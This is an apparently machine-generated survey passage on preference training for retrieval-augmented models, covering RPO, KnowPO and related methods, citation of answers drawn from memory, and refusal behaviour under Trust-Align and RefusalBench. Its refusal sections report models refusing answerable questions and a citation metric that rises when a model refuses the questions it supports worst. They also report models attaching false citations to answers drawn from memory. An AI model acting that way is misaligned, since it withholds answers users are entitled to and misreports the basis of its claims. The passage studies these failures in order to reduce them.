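Yan, Liu and Ling (2025) developed retrieval preference optimization (RPO), a variant of DPO for training a model to decide when its documents are wrong. They also argue that ordinary DPO is unsuitable for RAG.

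### How RPO builds its pairs

The model answers each training question twice, once with retrieved documents and once without. A program compares both answers with the known answer and keeps the question only if exactly one is correct. The correct answer becomes the chosen response and the other the rejected one.

This leaves two kinds of pairs. In the first kind, the model did not know the answer but found it in the documents. The program keeps these pairs only if the correct answer appears in the retrieved text. In the second kind, the model answered correctly from memory but got the question wrong after reading the documents. The program leaves out questions that the model gets right both times or wrong both times, because they don't show which source to trust.

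The procedure runs twice on training questions that all come from Natural Questions. The original model's answers supply the SFT data, and the fine-tuned model's answers then supply the preference pairs. For Llama-2-7B, filtering the SFT data in this way raised accuracy on three of four test sets but lowered it on Natural Questions itself, from 38.2% to 36.0%.

### The loss and its extra term

Let $q$ be the question and $D$ the retrieved documents, with $|D|$ tokens. The log-ratio $\rho(y)$ has the same meaning as before, with both the question and the documents in the input. The RPO loss for one pair is

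$$-\log \sigma\Big( \beta\,[\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l)] \;\pm\; \frac{\beta}{|D|} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(D \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(D \mid q)} \Big).$$

Without the last term, this is the DPO loss. The last term measures how much more probable the text of the documents has become, given the question, since training began. Its sign is positive if the chosen answer came from the documents and negative if it came from memory. Training can therefore lower the loss by making helpful documents more probable and misleading ones less probable.

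The model doesn't write documents when it answers a question, so this term can affect its answers only indirectly. The term plausibly helps because, to make a misleading document less probable, the model has to detect signs that the document is misleading, and it can then use the same signs when it answers.

Dividing by $|D|$ keeps the documents from outweighing the answers in the loss. In the earlier example with log-ratios of +2 and −3 and β = 0.1, the answers contribute 0.5 to the margin. If the chosen answer came from documents with 500 tokens and a total log-ratio of +100, the extra term adds only 0.02. Without the division it would add 10, and the loss would be almost zero whatever the answers' log-ratios were.

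The derivation does not quite lead to this formula. Yan and colleagues define a reward for an answer together with its documents. If a memory-based answer comes with no documents, its log-ratio should be conditioned on the question alone. If both answers come with the same documents, the extra term appears in both rewards and cancels. The published loss instead scores both answers with the documents and keeps the extra term, so it is best judged by its results.

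### Accuracy on four sets of questions

The table gives the percentage of correct answers. PopQA questions are about rarely viewed Wikipedia subjects, TriviaQA consists of trivia questions, and RGB is based on recent news.

| Model and method | PopQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | RGB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, no training | 48.8 | 22.0 | 52.5 | 91.6 |
| Llama-2-7B, SFT | 51.3 | 36.0 | 54.3 | 94.6 |
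| Llama-2-7B, SFT then DPO | 53.6 | 43.5 | 51.7 | 96.3 |
| Llama-2-7B, SFT then RPO | 55.8 | 45.3 | 57.6 | 97.3 |
| Llama-2-7B, Self-RAG | 54.9 | 42.4 | 68.9 | 92.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, no extra training | 59.0 | 41.3 | 65.8 | 96.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, SFT then RPO | 65.4 | 51.9 | 74.4 | 100.0 |

RPO improved on the starting model in every comparison, and it needs only one model call per question, whereas Self-RAG needs between 2 and 11. But with Llama-2-7B, Self-RAG scored 11 points higher than RPO on TriviaQA.

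The DPO row comes from the same pipeline without the extra term, so the gap between DPO and RPO measures what that term contributed. RPO scored 1.0 to 5.9 points higher. Its 2.2-point lead on PopQA, which has 1,399 test questions, is only slightly more than one standard error if the two models' errors are independent. Removing the SFT stage lowered accuracy more than removing the extra term did on all four sets. On Natural Questions, accuracy fell 10.4 points without the SFT stage and 1.8 points without the extra term.

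Yan and colleagues also tested Llama-2-7B on PopQA with only incorrect information in the documents. Accuracy was 18.6% without training, 19.5% after SFT, 19.3% after DPO and 23.5% after RPO. This is the best evidence for RPO's extra term, which is meant to help the model resist bad documents. The RPO model was still wrong more than three quarters of the time, partly because models often have not learned the correct facts about such obscure subjects.

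A deployed model also has no known answer to check against. It has to rely on signs such as how implausible a document's claim is, and models respond only weakly to these without special training. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, changed dates in retrieved passages and asked the same questions again. Qwen2.5-7B kept the original date in 4.6% of the cases with a clear outcome when they moved the date by 2 to 5 years, and in 16.3% when they moved it by 120 to 200 years. A small error, such as a height that is wrong by six metres, gives a model little reason to doubt a document, and the model may have no way to tell a false document from a newer one.

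### Whether the normalizing term cancels

The main mathematical objection to DPO in *RPO* concerns $Z$, the normalizing term in the derivation of DPO. Yan and colleagues condition the memory-based answer on the question alone and the other answer on the question and the documents. The difference between the rewards then contains

$$\beta \log Z(q) - \beta \log Z(q, D),$$

with its sign depending on which answer is preferred. These terms do not cancel.

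That is correct for those inputs. A deeper reason not to compare rewards this way is that preferences between answers to the same input can't determine how rewards for different inputs compare. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding any function of the input alone to a reward changes neither the preferences nor the best model.

But a developer can score both answers given the same input, the question and the documents, as PA-RAG does. The $Z$ terms then cancel. This comparison also matches deployment, where the model will have the documents in its input when it chooses between the answers.

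RPO's own loss scores the answers this way, and so does the DPO model in the table, which beat SFT on three of the four sets. Yan and colleagues accept that using the same input would solve the problem, but they object that the developer then has to pretend the model wrote the memory-based answer with the documents present. However, RPO treats its memory-based answers the same way.

### Answers from memory start out improbable

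When a retrieved document contains "324 metres", a model may assign a very low probability to "330 metres", even if it would have given that answer without the document. Yan and colleagues argue that DPO can't close this gap, because the penalty for moving away from the reference model also preserves the reference model's tendency to follow documents.

Their proof assumes that training can change each answer's log probability by only a small amount. If the initial gap between the answers is more than twice that amount, their order can't change. But the penalty doesn't impose this limit. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) shows that if one answer is always preferred, perfect optimization would make it infinitely more probable than the other.

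In practice, training stops long before that. Chen and colleagues give an exact condition for when DPO has corrected the order of a pair. If the reference model finds the rejected answer $k$ times as probable as the chosen one, the loss on the pair must fall to

$$-\log \sigma(\beta \log k).$$

The table applies this formula with β = 0.1. The last column gives the pair's weight in training when the order changes, compared with 0.5 at the start.

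| Rejected answer initially more probable by a factor of | Loss needed | Weight of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.585 | 0.443 |
| 1,000 | 0.406 | 0.334 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.224 | 0.201 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.119 | 0.112 |

With a factor of 1,000, the pair still has two thirds of its original weight when the order changes, so the loss itself is not much of an obstacle. Larger gaps are harder to close. Chen and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on general preference data and found that DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the wrongly ordered pairs when held-out loss was lowest. The hardest pairs to learn were much longer than the easy ones, so short factual answers should be less of a problem. Yan and colleagues do not report how large the gaps in their pairs were.

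RPO does not remove this difficulty, because it scores the answers against the same reference model and its extra term can lower the loss without changing how the model ranks them. SFT on correct answers before preference training is a more direct remedy, since it makes those answers more probable when the documents are present. This may be why removing SFT hurt RPO so much.

Another remedy is reinforcement learning. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) introduces Knowledgeable-R1, which samples answers without documents, then rewards the model for giving the correct ones again when documents are in the input. It also reduces the penalty when a memory-based answer is worse than one based on the documents, so that the model doesn't stop using its memory. The next table gives accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B on the three parts of ConFiQA. GRPO here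 samples answers only with documents present.

| Method | Correct documents | False documents |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 74.4 / 65.7 / 66.4 | 11.3 / 13.5 / 8.1 |
| GRPO | 80.0 / 77.6 / 77.4 | 26.0 / 26.9 / 19.7 |
| Knowledgeable-R1 | 80.9 / 75.1 / 75.5 | 29.4 / 43.9 / 37.3 |

Each cell gives the scores for QA, MR and MC, in that order. The new method helped most on questions that combine several facts, but it lowered scores by about 2 points when the documents were correct. However, training used equal numbers of true and false ConFiQA documents, and the false ones can contain obvious traces of editing, like the garbled sentence about Mumbai. The model may have learned to recognize those traces, which would not help against a well-written false document.

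### Judging relevance instead of truth

*KnowPO* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) trains a model to follow a document that contains an answer, and to use its memory only if no document contains one. This aim is more modest because the model has to judge only whether a document is relevant, which it can often tell from the text, and not whether the document is true.

Each input contains four documents. In the "conflicting" inputs, one of them gives an answer that contradicts the model's memory, and that answer may itself be false. In the "irrelevant" inputs, two documents are about the right subject but don't contain the answer, and two are about something else. Zhang and colleagues build three types of pairs:

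- With conflicting documents, they prefer the document's answer to the model's remembered answer.
- With the same documents, they also prefer it to a wrong answer that GPT-4 picked from elsewhere in the text.
- With irrelevant documents, they prefer the remembered answer to a wrong answer from the text.

In one example, a user asks who the Democratic candidate was in the 2024 US presidential election. A document about Kamala Harris's nomination makes her the preferred answer. If the documents cover only the 1968 election, the preferred answer is Joe Biden, because that is the answer the model learned in training, even though he had withdrawn from the race.

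The scores below are for Zhang and colleagues' own test set, made from the reading comprehension dataset SQuAD 2.0. The first number in each cell is how often the model followed a conflicting document, and the second is how often it gave its remembered answer when the documents were irrelevant.

| Training | Baichuan2-7B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5 / 9.8 | 52.7 / 12.0 |
| SFT | 71.1 / 36.5 | 76.0 / 42.9 |
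| SFT then DPO | 80.6 / 38.8 | 76.1 / 44.6 |
| SFT then DPO, lengths not balanced | 54.5 / 43.5 | 61.4 / 50.3 |

SFT brought most of the improvement, and DPO added very little on Llama-2-13B. The last row shows that a difference in answer length can undo the training. Answers from memory were longer than answers from documents, so DPO taught the models to prefer memory unless the answers were rewritten to similar lengths. More pairs that favored documents made the model follow documents more but also made it easier to distract, so Zhang and colleagues kept the opposing types in equal numbers.

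Liu, Jiang and colleagues designed *RoseRAG* (2025) for models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, which are easily misled by irrelevant documents. The model receives the question, the documents and the correct answer, and writes an explanation of how to reach that answer. The pipeline keeps the explanation only if the model can produce the correct answer from it. The kept explanations serve as the preferred responses in training, and ordinary RAG responses as the rejected ones.

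RoseRAG's pipeline picks, from several candidates, the chosen response with the lowest probability under the model and the rejected response with the highest. These pairs have the largest probability gaps, which would be hard to correct with DPO. RoseRAG instead uses ORPO, a loss that combines SFT on the chosen response with a penalty based on the odds of the two responses. ORPO has no reference model, so the penalty falls below log 2 only when the chosen response is more probable than the rejected one.

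On HotpotQA, RoseRAG raised the share of exactly correct answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B from 27.2% with ordinary RAG to 34.8%. Without the selection of hard pairs, the share was 30.6%. Three other preference losses, all of which can include an SFT term, gave similar results, so the choice of pairs seems to have mattered more than the loss. The prompt also includes an instruction to make an informed guess if the documents are insufficient, and not to answer "Unknown". That may raise accuracy, but it can also produce answers with no source.

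### Letting the user choose the source

Sometimes the user or developer knows whether the document or the model's prior knowledge deserves more trust. Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, give the example of a newspaper opinion piece. A model should rely on the text to summarize the piece's argument, but draw on its prior knowledge to criticize it.

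Minder and colleagues fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1, Mistral and Gemma-2 on questions with a false context and an instruction to follow or ignore it. For example, a model might read that Paris is in England and have to answer "England" or "France" as instructed. The models reached 85% to 95% accuracy, with an answer counting as correct only if the model also responded correctly to the opposite instruction. The researchers then found a single direction in one layer of each model that represents whether to follow the context or the model's prior knowledge. Changing the model's internal state along this direction switches which of the two it uses, and the same direction also worked in versions of the model without this fine-tuning.

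*Parameters vs. Context* (2025) offers a gradual setting that requires no training. The method, CK-PLUG, predicts each token both with and without the documents. If adding the documents makes the model less certain, the method treats this as a sign of conflict and scores each candidate token $t$ by

$$\alpha \log p(t \mid q) + (1-\alpha) \log \frac{p(t \mid q, D)}{p(t \mid q)}.$$

At α = 1, the score depends only on the model's memory. At α = 0, it favors tokens that the documents have made more probable. At α = 0.5, it is half the ordinary log probability, so the most probable token stays the same. On Natural Questions with altered documents, Llama-3-8B normally answered from memory in 43.5% of the cases where it gave either the answer from memory or the one in the documents. Changing α moved this share between 9.9% and 71.9%.

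Such a control suits an application whose documents are consistently good or bad, though it cannot identify which documents are wrong. CK-PLUG also has an automatic mode that sets α from the model's uncertainty, but in the Knowledgeable-R1 experiments, CK-PLUG did no better than ordinary prompting on false documents.

### Citing an answer that comes from memory

RPO's tests score the accuracy of answers but not their citations. In a cited response, a correct answer from memory is a problem because the documents contain nothing to support it, yet models tend to cite a document anyway. In experiments by Abbas and colleagues, the four models with more than 1.5 billion parameters cited a document for 89% to 100% of the claims they made from memory, about as often as for claims from the documents. The cited passages could not support the claims from memory, because the researchers had removed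 the original value from every passage.

Attribution checkers did not detect the problem reliably. Abbas and colleagues suggest that a model answering from memory picks a passage that agrees with its memory, but no passage in this test stated the remembered value. The checkers more likely overlooked a changed date.

Suppose a response begins with two correctly cited statements: "Gustave Eiffel's company finished the tower in March 1889 (A). Workers repaint it about every seven years (C)." The model learned a height of 330 metres in training, but document B gives 324. The table shows the model's options.

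| What the response adds | Citation recall | Recall without marked statements and refusals |
|---|---|---|
| The tower is 324 metres tall (B). | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The tower is 330 metres tall (B). | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| The tower is 330 metres tall. | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| The tower is 330 metres tall. | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| I can't give a reliable height. | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Document B gives a height of 324 metres (B). The tower is now 330 metres tall. | 0.75 | 1.00 |
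| Nothing | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Under the usual definition of recall, a model gets a perfect score only if it gives the outdated answer or says nothing about the height. Training on that score therefore works against RPO. Leaving the correct height uncited is better than giving it a false citation, because the latter also lowers precision to 0.67. But a reader can't tell whether an uncited statement comes from the model's memory or is missing its citation.

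Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *CiteEval*, propose leaving statements that come purely from the model's memory out of citation scoring. Their annotators put 3.1% of statements in this category in a sample of responses from GPT-4o and Llama-3 models. But the annotators did not rate the citations on such statements, so the false citation in "330 metres (B)" would also go unscored. The right-hand column of the table avoids this by excluding only refusals and statements that the response itself marks as background knowledge.

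This rule has its own loophole, because a model could mark every statement it failed to support. A developer would also need to report how many statements the model marks and check those statements against known answers.

*Towards Verifiable Generation* (2023) already uses a mark, "[NA]", for sentences containing knowledge that is missing from the sources. The mark can appear alongside ordinary citations if the sources support part of the sentence. *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024) trains a model to cite the documents from which it learned a fact. Such a model could give a real citation for an answer from memory, though not to one of the retrieved documents.

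Refusal is the safer choice if neither the documents nor the model's memory is reliable, but in the Eiffel Tower example it would withhold a correct answer. *UniKnow* (2025) bases refusals on both sources, and counts a question as known only if the model answers it correctly with some consistency.

Reporting both heights gives the reader the most information, and some models already do something similar. In 25.7% of the cases that Abbas and colleagues recorded, Qwen2.5-14B repeated the altered date, gave the date from its training and objected to the source, while the smaller Qwen models almost never did this.

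Preference pairs could teach a model to mark answers that come from its own knowledge. When a document is wrong, the chosen response would give the remembered answer with the mark, and the rejected response would give the same answer with a false citation. Other pairs would need a correct document and a rejected response that uses the mark unnecessarily, or the model could learn to prefer the mark everywhere. KnowPO's pairs already have this balance, because the phrase "Supplemental knowledge does not answer this question, but based on my knowledge" introduces the chosen response when the documents are irrelevant and a rejected one when they contain an answer. That wording would have to change for a document that gives a wrong answer, since such a document does answer the question.

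## Refusals: answering too much and answering too little

A model trained for complete groundedness should answer a question if the documents contain an answer and refuse if they don't. Preference training can teach it to refuse, but the model may then also refuse questions that it could have answered. Researchers call this over-refusal. (In safety research, the same word means refusing a harmless request, which harmful text among the retrieved documents can also cause, as *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) found.)

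### What counts as answerable

Song and colleagues count a question as answerable if the documents support at least one claim in the known answer. They check for support with a word search and then with the entailment model TRUE.

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context as sufficient if it contains all the information needed for a definite and plausible answer, even if that answer is false. This definition doesn't require a known answer.

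The two definitions can conflict. Suppose a user asks who built the Eiffel Tower, when it was built, and how tall it is, but the model receives only document A, which gives the builder and the date. The question is answerable because the document supports two of the three claims, but the context is insufficient because the height is missing. Suppose instead that the user asks only for the height, the known answer is 330 metres, and the model receives only the 2019 document, which gives 324. The context is sufficient, but the question counts as unanswerable. Training on that label would teach the model to refuse, even though nothing in the document shows that its figure is out of date.

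The labels also contain errors. On 115 difficult examples labelled by people, Joren and colleagues found that TRUE recognized 72.6% of the sufficient contexts and a simple word search recognized 75.8%. A rule that requires a context to pass both tests, as Song and colleagues' does, could have recognized at most 72.6%. Gemini 1.5 Pro classified 93% of all 115 examples correctly without seeing the known answers.

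When Song and colleagues dropped the TRUE check, the number of questions counted as answerable rose from 610 to 779 of 948 on ASQA, and from 295 to 586 of 1,000 on QAMPARI. Some of the additional questions are false matches, but others are probably answerable questions that TRUE missed. If so, some refusals that Trust-Score counts as correct are over-refusals.

### How Trust-Score treats refusals

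Trust-Score is the average of three scores: grounded refusals, answer correctness and citation F1.

The grounded refusals score is the average of two F1 scores, one for answering and one for refusing. For answering, precision is the share of answered questions that were answerable, and recall is the share of answerable questions that the model answered. For refusing, precision is the share of refused questions that were unanswerable, and recall is the share of unanswerable questions that the model refused.

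A model can score well above zero without reading the documents. Let $p$ be the share of answerable questions. A model that always answers has an answering precision of $p$ and a recall of 1, so its F1 for answering is $2p/(1+p)$. Its F1 for refusing is 0, and the average is

$$\frac{p}{1+p}.$$

By the same reasoning, a model that always refuses scores

$$\frac{1-p}{2-p}.$$

A model that answers a random share $a$ of the questions can do better. Its expected score is approximately

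$$\frac{pa}{p+a} + \frac{(1-p)(1-a)}{2-p-a}.$$

This is highest at $a = p$, where it equals one half for any value of $p$. A model that guesses can therefore expect a score of at most 50, which is a better reference point than either extreme. The table compares these baselines with Llama-3-8B after training on the Trust-Align pairs.

| Test set | Answerable | Always answer | Always refuse | Best random guessing | Llama-3-8B after DPO |
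|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | 64.3% | 39.2 | 26.3 | 50 | 65.5 |
| QAMPARI | 29.5% | 22.8 | 41.3 | 50 | 70.7 |
| ELI5 | 20.7% | 17.1 | 44.2 | 50 | 63.6 |
| ExpertQA | 31.4% | 23.9 | 40.7 | 50 | 67.1 |

Trust-Score measures answer correctness using only the known claims that the documents support. If document A is the only one supplied, a response that gives the builder and the date receives full marks. Adding the height from memory would not raise this score, but it would raise ALCE's correctness score.

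Let $S$ be the sum of these marks over all questions that are both answerable and answered. Dividing $S$ by the number of answered questions gives a precision, and dividing it by the number of answerable questions gives a recall. Their harmonic mean simplifies to

$$F_1 = \frac{2S}{\text{answered} + \text{answerable}}.$$

Answering one more question raises Trust-Score's answer-correctness F1 if the expected mark for that answer is more than half the current F1. A model with an F1 of 0.54 gains from any answer with an expected mark above 0.27, so the metric rewards answering when in doubt. This helps explain why Llama-3-8B scored higher on answer correctness when it answered every question (56.5) than when it had learned to refuse (53.9).

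A separate measure estimates how often models give correct answers that the documents can't support. For each answered question, it takes the share of claims in the response that match the known answer but do not appear in the documents, then averages these shares. On ASQA, the average was 12.7% for GPT-4 with prompting and 8.7% for Llama-3-8B after DPO. Llama-3-8B has no useful baseline from before training, because it answered only 14 questions under the same prompt. The measure can wrongly count an answer as coming from the model's memory when only the wording differs, for example if the document gives a height in feet and the answer gives it in metres. It also misses cases where the model answers from memory but the documents contain the same answer.

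### What the refusal pairs changed

Prompting alone made smaller models switch between extremes. Without further training, Llama-3-8B answered 89.7% of ASQA questions under the ordinary instructions. When Song and colleagues told it to apologize if no document contained the answer, it answered only 1.5%. The same instruction lowered GPT-4's rate only from 92.7% to 86.8%. *Enhancing Legal LLMs through Metadata-Enriched RAG Pipelines and Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports the same problem in small models, which often refused when told to refuse if necessary and almost always answered without that instruction. It proposes DPO as a remedy, as does *Enhancing RAG with Active Learning on Conversation Records* (2025).

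In Trust-Align, a refusal is the chosen response for unanswerable questions and can be the rejected response for answerable ones. The table shows the effect on Llama-3-8B's answers to ASQA, with counts calculated from the published rates.

| Training | Answerable questions answered (of 610) | Unanswerable questions answered (of 338) | Share of all questions answered | Grounded refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
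| DPO without unanswerable questions | 610 | 338 | 100% | 39.2 |
| SFT on all chosen responses | 489 | 165 | 69.0% | 66.1 |
| DPO on all pairs | 416 | 119 | 56.4% | 65.5 |

The first row doesn't show what happens when training ignores refusals. If the over-refusal pairs stayed in the data, refusals appeared only as rejected responses, and training discouraged them.

Compared with SFT, DPO prevented 46 unsupported answers but caused 73 more refusals of answerable questions. This trade-off is worthwhile only if an unsupported answer does at least 1.6 times as much harm as an unnecessary refusal. The grounded refusals score hardly changed, so DPO mainly made this model more cautious rather than better at distinguishing answerable from unanswerable questions.

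DPO reduced the share of questions answered for seven of the nine models on ASQA and on ELI5, but for only four on QAMPARI. Llama-3.2-3B went from answering 28% of QAMPARI questions after SFT to 48% after DPO, although only 29.5% were answerable. The same preference pairs can therefore make one model too cautious and another too willing to answer.

Song and colleagues expect the share of questions a good model answers to match the share that are answerable. But a model can match that share and still answer the wrong questions. On ELI5, Llama-2-7B answered 21.6% of the questions after DPO, close to the 20.7% that were answerable. Yet it answered only 89 of the 207 answerable questions, along with 127 unanswerable ones.

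### Over-refusal on unfamiliar questions

The trained models were even more cautious on ExpertQA, which was not part of their training data. Of its 2,169 questions, 682 (31.4%) are answerable. After DPO, Llama-3.2-3B answered only 7.2% of all the questions. It answered 128 of the answerable ones and refused the other 554.

This model still scored well above its untrained version on Trust-Score, at 49.0 compared with 41.0. Its answer correctness had fallen from 33.5 to 11.7, but its citation F1 had risen from 38.4 to 78.4. Qwen-2.5-3B also scored 49.0 while answering more than twice as many questions, so the overall score doesn't show how often a model answers.

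Llama-3-8B scored 54.9 after training and GPT-4 scored 54.7 with prompting, but GPT-4 answered far more questions. It answered 90% of the answerable questions and 64% of the unanswerable ones, while Llama answered 38% and 7%. A user who can easily check the sources might prefer GPT-4, but one who will act on the answer without checking might prefer Llama.

How much a model refuses also depends on details of training that seem unrelated to refusals. When Song and colleagues kept the most severe 25% of errors instead of 50%, the share of questions that Llama-3.2-3B answered fell from 17.5% to 4.1% on ELI5 and from 48.2% to 18.3% on QAMPARI. They selected the same fraction of errors from answerable and unanswerable questions, so a change in the balance between the two groups is unlikely to explain the drop. Developers should therefore measure over-refusal again after any change to the data.

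### Why refusing can raise the citation score

Trust-Score averages citation recall and precision over answered questions only. A model can therefore raise its citation score without improving any citations by refusing the questions whose answers it supports least well. For example, a model that scores 90 on each of 60 easy questions and 50 on each of 40 hard ones averages 74. If it refuses all the hard questions, its average rises to 90.

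Untrained Llama-3-8B shows how large this selection effect can be. Under the ordinary instructions, its citation F1 on ASQA was 61.6. With the instruction to refuse if necessary, the score rose to 86.5 without any training, above GPT-4's 84.4, but the model gave only 14 answers. The new instruction may also have changed how the model wrote those answers, and an average over 14 responses is imprecise.

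The same effect complicates the results for refusal pairs. DPO with unanswerable questions in the data gave Llama-3-8B a citation F1 of 88.3, compared with 81.4 without them. The model also answered 413 fewer questions. If those 413 answers would have scored about 72 on average, answering fewer questions could by itself account for the whole gain. That average is plausible because most of the 413 questions were unanswerable, and answers to such questions are hard to support with citations.

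Selection is a weaker explanation for DPO's advantage over SFT. The DPO version of Llama-3-8B gave 119 fewer answers than the SFT version, while citation recall rose from 86.1 to 88.9 and precision from 76.4 to 87.6. If DPO had only removed 119 of the SFT model's answers and left the rest unchanged, the removed answers would have needed an average recall of 73, which is believable, and an average precision of 26, which is implausibly low. Preference training therefore probably did improve precision.

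Some models also cited better while answering more. Llama-3.2-3B went from answering 68% of ASQA questions after SFT to 78% after DPO, and its citation F1 still rose from 75.6 to 84.2. Phi-3.5-mini answered almost the same share after DPO as after SFT, and its citation F1 rose by 2.6 points.

Counting refusals under ALCE's definition of recall has a drawback too, because it would treat a refusal as a statement without a citation and score it 0, even if refusing was correct. Llama-3.2-3B's citation F1 on ExpertQA would then be 5.7 instead of 78.4, because its precision and recall would both shrink in proportion to the share of questions it answered.

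A fairer comparison would score two models only on the questions that both answered. To measure how useful each model is overall, a developer can instead average its scores over all answerable questions, counting each refusal as 0. Both calculations require the scores for individual questions, not just the published averages.

### How well other models know when to refuse

Joren and colleagues tested several 2024 models on their 115 labelled examples. Each cell gives the percentages of correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers.

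| Model | Sufficient context | Insufficient context |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1 / 1.6 / 14.3 | 9.6 / 50.0 / 40.4 |
| GPT-4o | 82.5 / 4.8 / 12.7 | 23.1 / 61.5 / 15.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7 / 11.1 / 3.2 | 9.6 / 53.8 / 36.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4 / 3.2 / 25.4 | 9.6 / 55.8 / 34.6 |

These models rarely refused unnecessarily, but they often gave a wrong answer when they should have abstained. Supplying documents seemed to make them guess more often. In one comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them.

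Abstaining whenever the context is insufficient would also eliminate some correct answers. On larger question sets, models often answered correctly despite insufficient context, sometimes because the documents supplied one fact and the model had learned the other in training. For example, a document might list the actresses in a film but not the role one of them played in a television series. An answer that combines the two sources is useful but not fully grounded in the documents.

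A year later, *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 30 models on questions and documents with deliberately introduced flaws, including missing information, contradictions, ambiguous wording and false assumptions in the question. A model should still answer if the flaw is slight, but refuse if it is moderate or severe. To get credit for a refusal, it also has to name the right kind of flaw.

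None of the frontier models exceeded 80% on both answering and refusing. Claude 4 Sonnet had the best refusal accuracy with single documents, at 73.0%, but reached only 36.1% with several documents. GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the questions it should have refused, but it wrongly refused more than 60% of the answerable ones. Its rate of wrong refusals would probably be lower on ordinary questions, because the benchmark's answerable questions contain slight flaws designed to trigger refusals.

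Models that missed fewer necessary refusals tended to refuse more answerable questions (the correlation between the two errors was −0.78). More reasoning did not help much. Allowing Claude 4 Sonnet up to 4,096 reasoning tokens improved its refusal accuracy by less than one point.

Muhamed and colleagues also compared OLMo-2 checkpoints after SFT with those after general preference training with DPO. Refusal accuracy was higher after DPO at every model size, and it more than tripled for the 7-billion-parameter model. But this was the only size at which DPO lowered answer accuracy, which suggests that some of the gain came from refusing more often overall. Even after DPO, refusal accuracy remained low, from 5.1% for the smallest model to 19.3% for the largest.

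A model that abstains when evidence is missing may still answer when the evidence is false. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* gave small models either passages that all lacked the answer, or one passage with an altered answer alongside four that lacked the answer. An explicit instruction to abstain worked well when the evidence was missing but not when it was misleading. Before labelling misleading cases for training, a developer has to decide whether the model should repeat the altered answer or abstain.

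### How many refusals to include

In Trust-Align, a refusal is the chosen response in just under a third of the preference pairs. Song and colleagues did not test other proportions, except by removing all the unanswerable questions.

A smaller share of "I don't know" answers did not work in SFT. Joren and colleagues fine-tuned three versions of Mistral-7B on 2,000 questions with retrieved documents. In the first version they kept the known answers. In the second they changed a random 20% of the answers to "I don't know", and in the third they changed 20% but chose only questions where the context was insufficient. The table gives the percentages of correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers.

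| Training | Musique | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8 / 11.8 / 59.4 | 46.6 / 9.2 / 44.2 |
| Known answers only | 31.4 / 0.0 / 68.6 | 43.4 / 0.0 / 56.6 |
| 20% "I don't know", at random | 23.0 / 1.2 / 75.8 | 41.6 / 0.8 / 57.6 |
| 20% "I don't know", insufficient context only | 23.0 / 2.2 / 74.8 | 41.2 / 2.0 / 56.8 |

Training on refusals made the model abstain less than it had before training. One likely reason is that most of the examples with insufficient context still had an ordinary answer. In the HotpotQA data, about 44% of contexts were sufficient, so about 1,120 of the 2,000 examples should have had a refusal as the answer. Only 400 of these were changed to refusals, and the other 720 or so still trained the model to answer without enough evidence.

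The choice of checkpoint may also have contributed. Joren and colleagues report that results varied widely between checkpoints, and they kept the one with the most correct answers. Selecting this way favors models that keep guessing, because an abstention never counts as correct.

In preference data, every question that the retrieved documents can't answer should have a refusal as its chosen response. A developer can then vary the number of these pairs and measure unsupported answers and unnecessary refusals separately on held-out questions. Including the same questions with useful documents, and making a refusal the rejected response, lets the model practice both refusing and answering.

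### Near-miss documents and partial answers

Unanswerable questions are too easy if the documents supplied with them are about something else, because the model can learn to refuse whenever the subject doesn't match. Song and colleagues therefore used related documents that don't contain the answer. A question about the Eiffel Tower's height might come with documents about its location, its paint and its lifts.

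An even closer contrast would use the same document twice, once complete and once with the height removed. The chosen response would be an answer when the document is complete and a refusal when the height is missing. The methods in *RefusalBench* could produce such examples automatically, although Muhamed and colleagues warn that models trained this way could learn the patterns of the edits. The test set should therefore contain kinds of missing information that the training data does not.

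The best response is often a partial answer. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) studies questions that the documents only partly cover, so a model should answer the covered parts and abstain on the rest. Most earlier benchmarks can't measure whether a model does this because they give one score to the whole response.

Trust-Align's pairs also do not teach the model to give a partial answer and say what is missing. If the documents support one claim out of three, the chosen response contains that claim and does not mention the gap. The prompt also tells the model to write nothing except the apology when it refuses. With only document A, a more helpful response to the Eiffel Tower question would be "Gustave Eiffel's company finished the tower in March 1889 (A). The documents don't give its height."

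Preference pairs could use this as the chosen response and reject either a complete refusal or a response that adds the height from memory and falsely cites A. The scoring would also need to change, because the uncited sentence about the missing height would halve citation recall. Trust-Align's refusal detector looks for text similar to the standard apology, so it could also mistake the whole response for a refusal if that sentence used the apology's wording.

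### Deciding outside the model

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and use a separate program to decide whether to show its answer. Joren and colleagues combine the model's estimate of how likely its answer is to be correct with another model's judgment of whether the context is sufficient. A logistic regression turns these two signals into a score, and the system abstains if the score falls below a chosen threshold.

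Adding the second signal to the model's confidence raised Gemma 2 27B's accuracy on answered questions in HotpotQA by more than 10 percentage points when the system answered only the questions it was surest about. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the gain was more than 5 points when it answered about 70% of the questions. On Musique, the second signal did not improve accuracy for Gemma, which got most answers wrong.

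The threshold can be stricter for medical questions than for casual ones, without retraining the model. But the method can only withhold whole answers, and it can't recover an answer that an over-cautious model refused to write. It is therefore better suited to a model that answers too much than to one like Llama-3.2-3B after Trust-Align.

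## Completeness and length of answers after training

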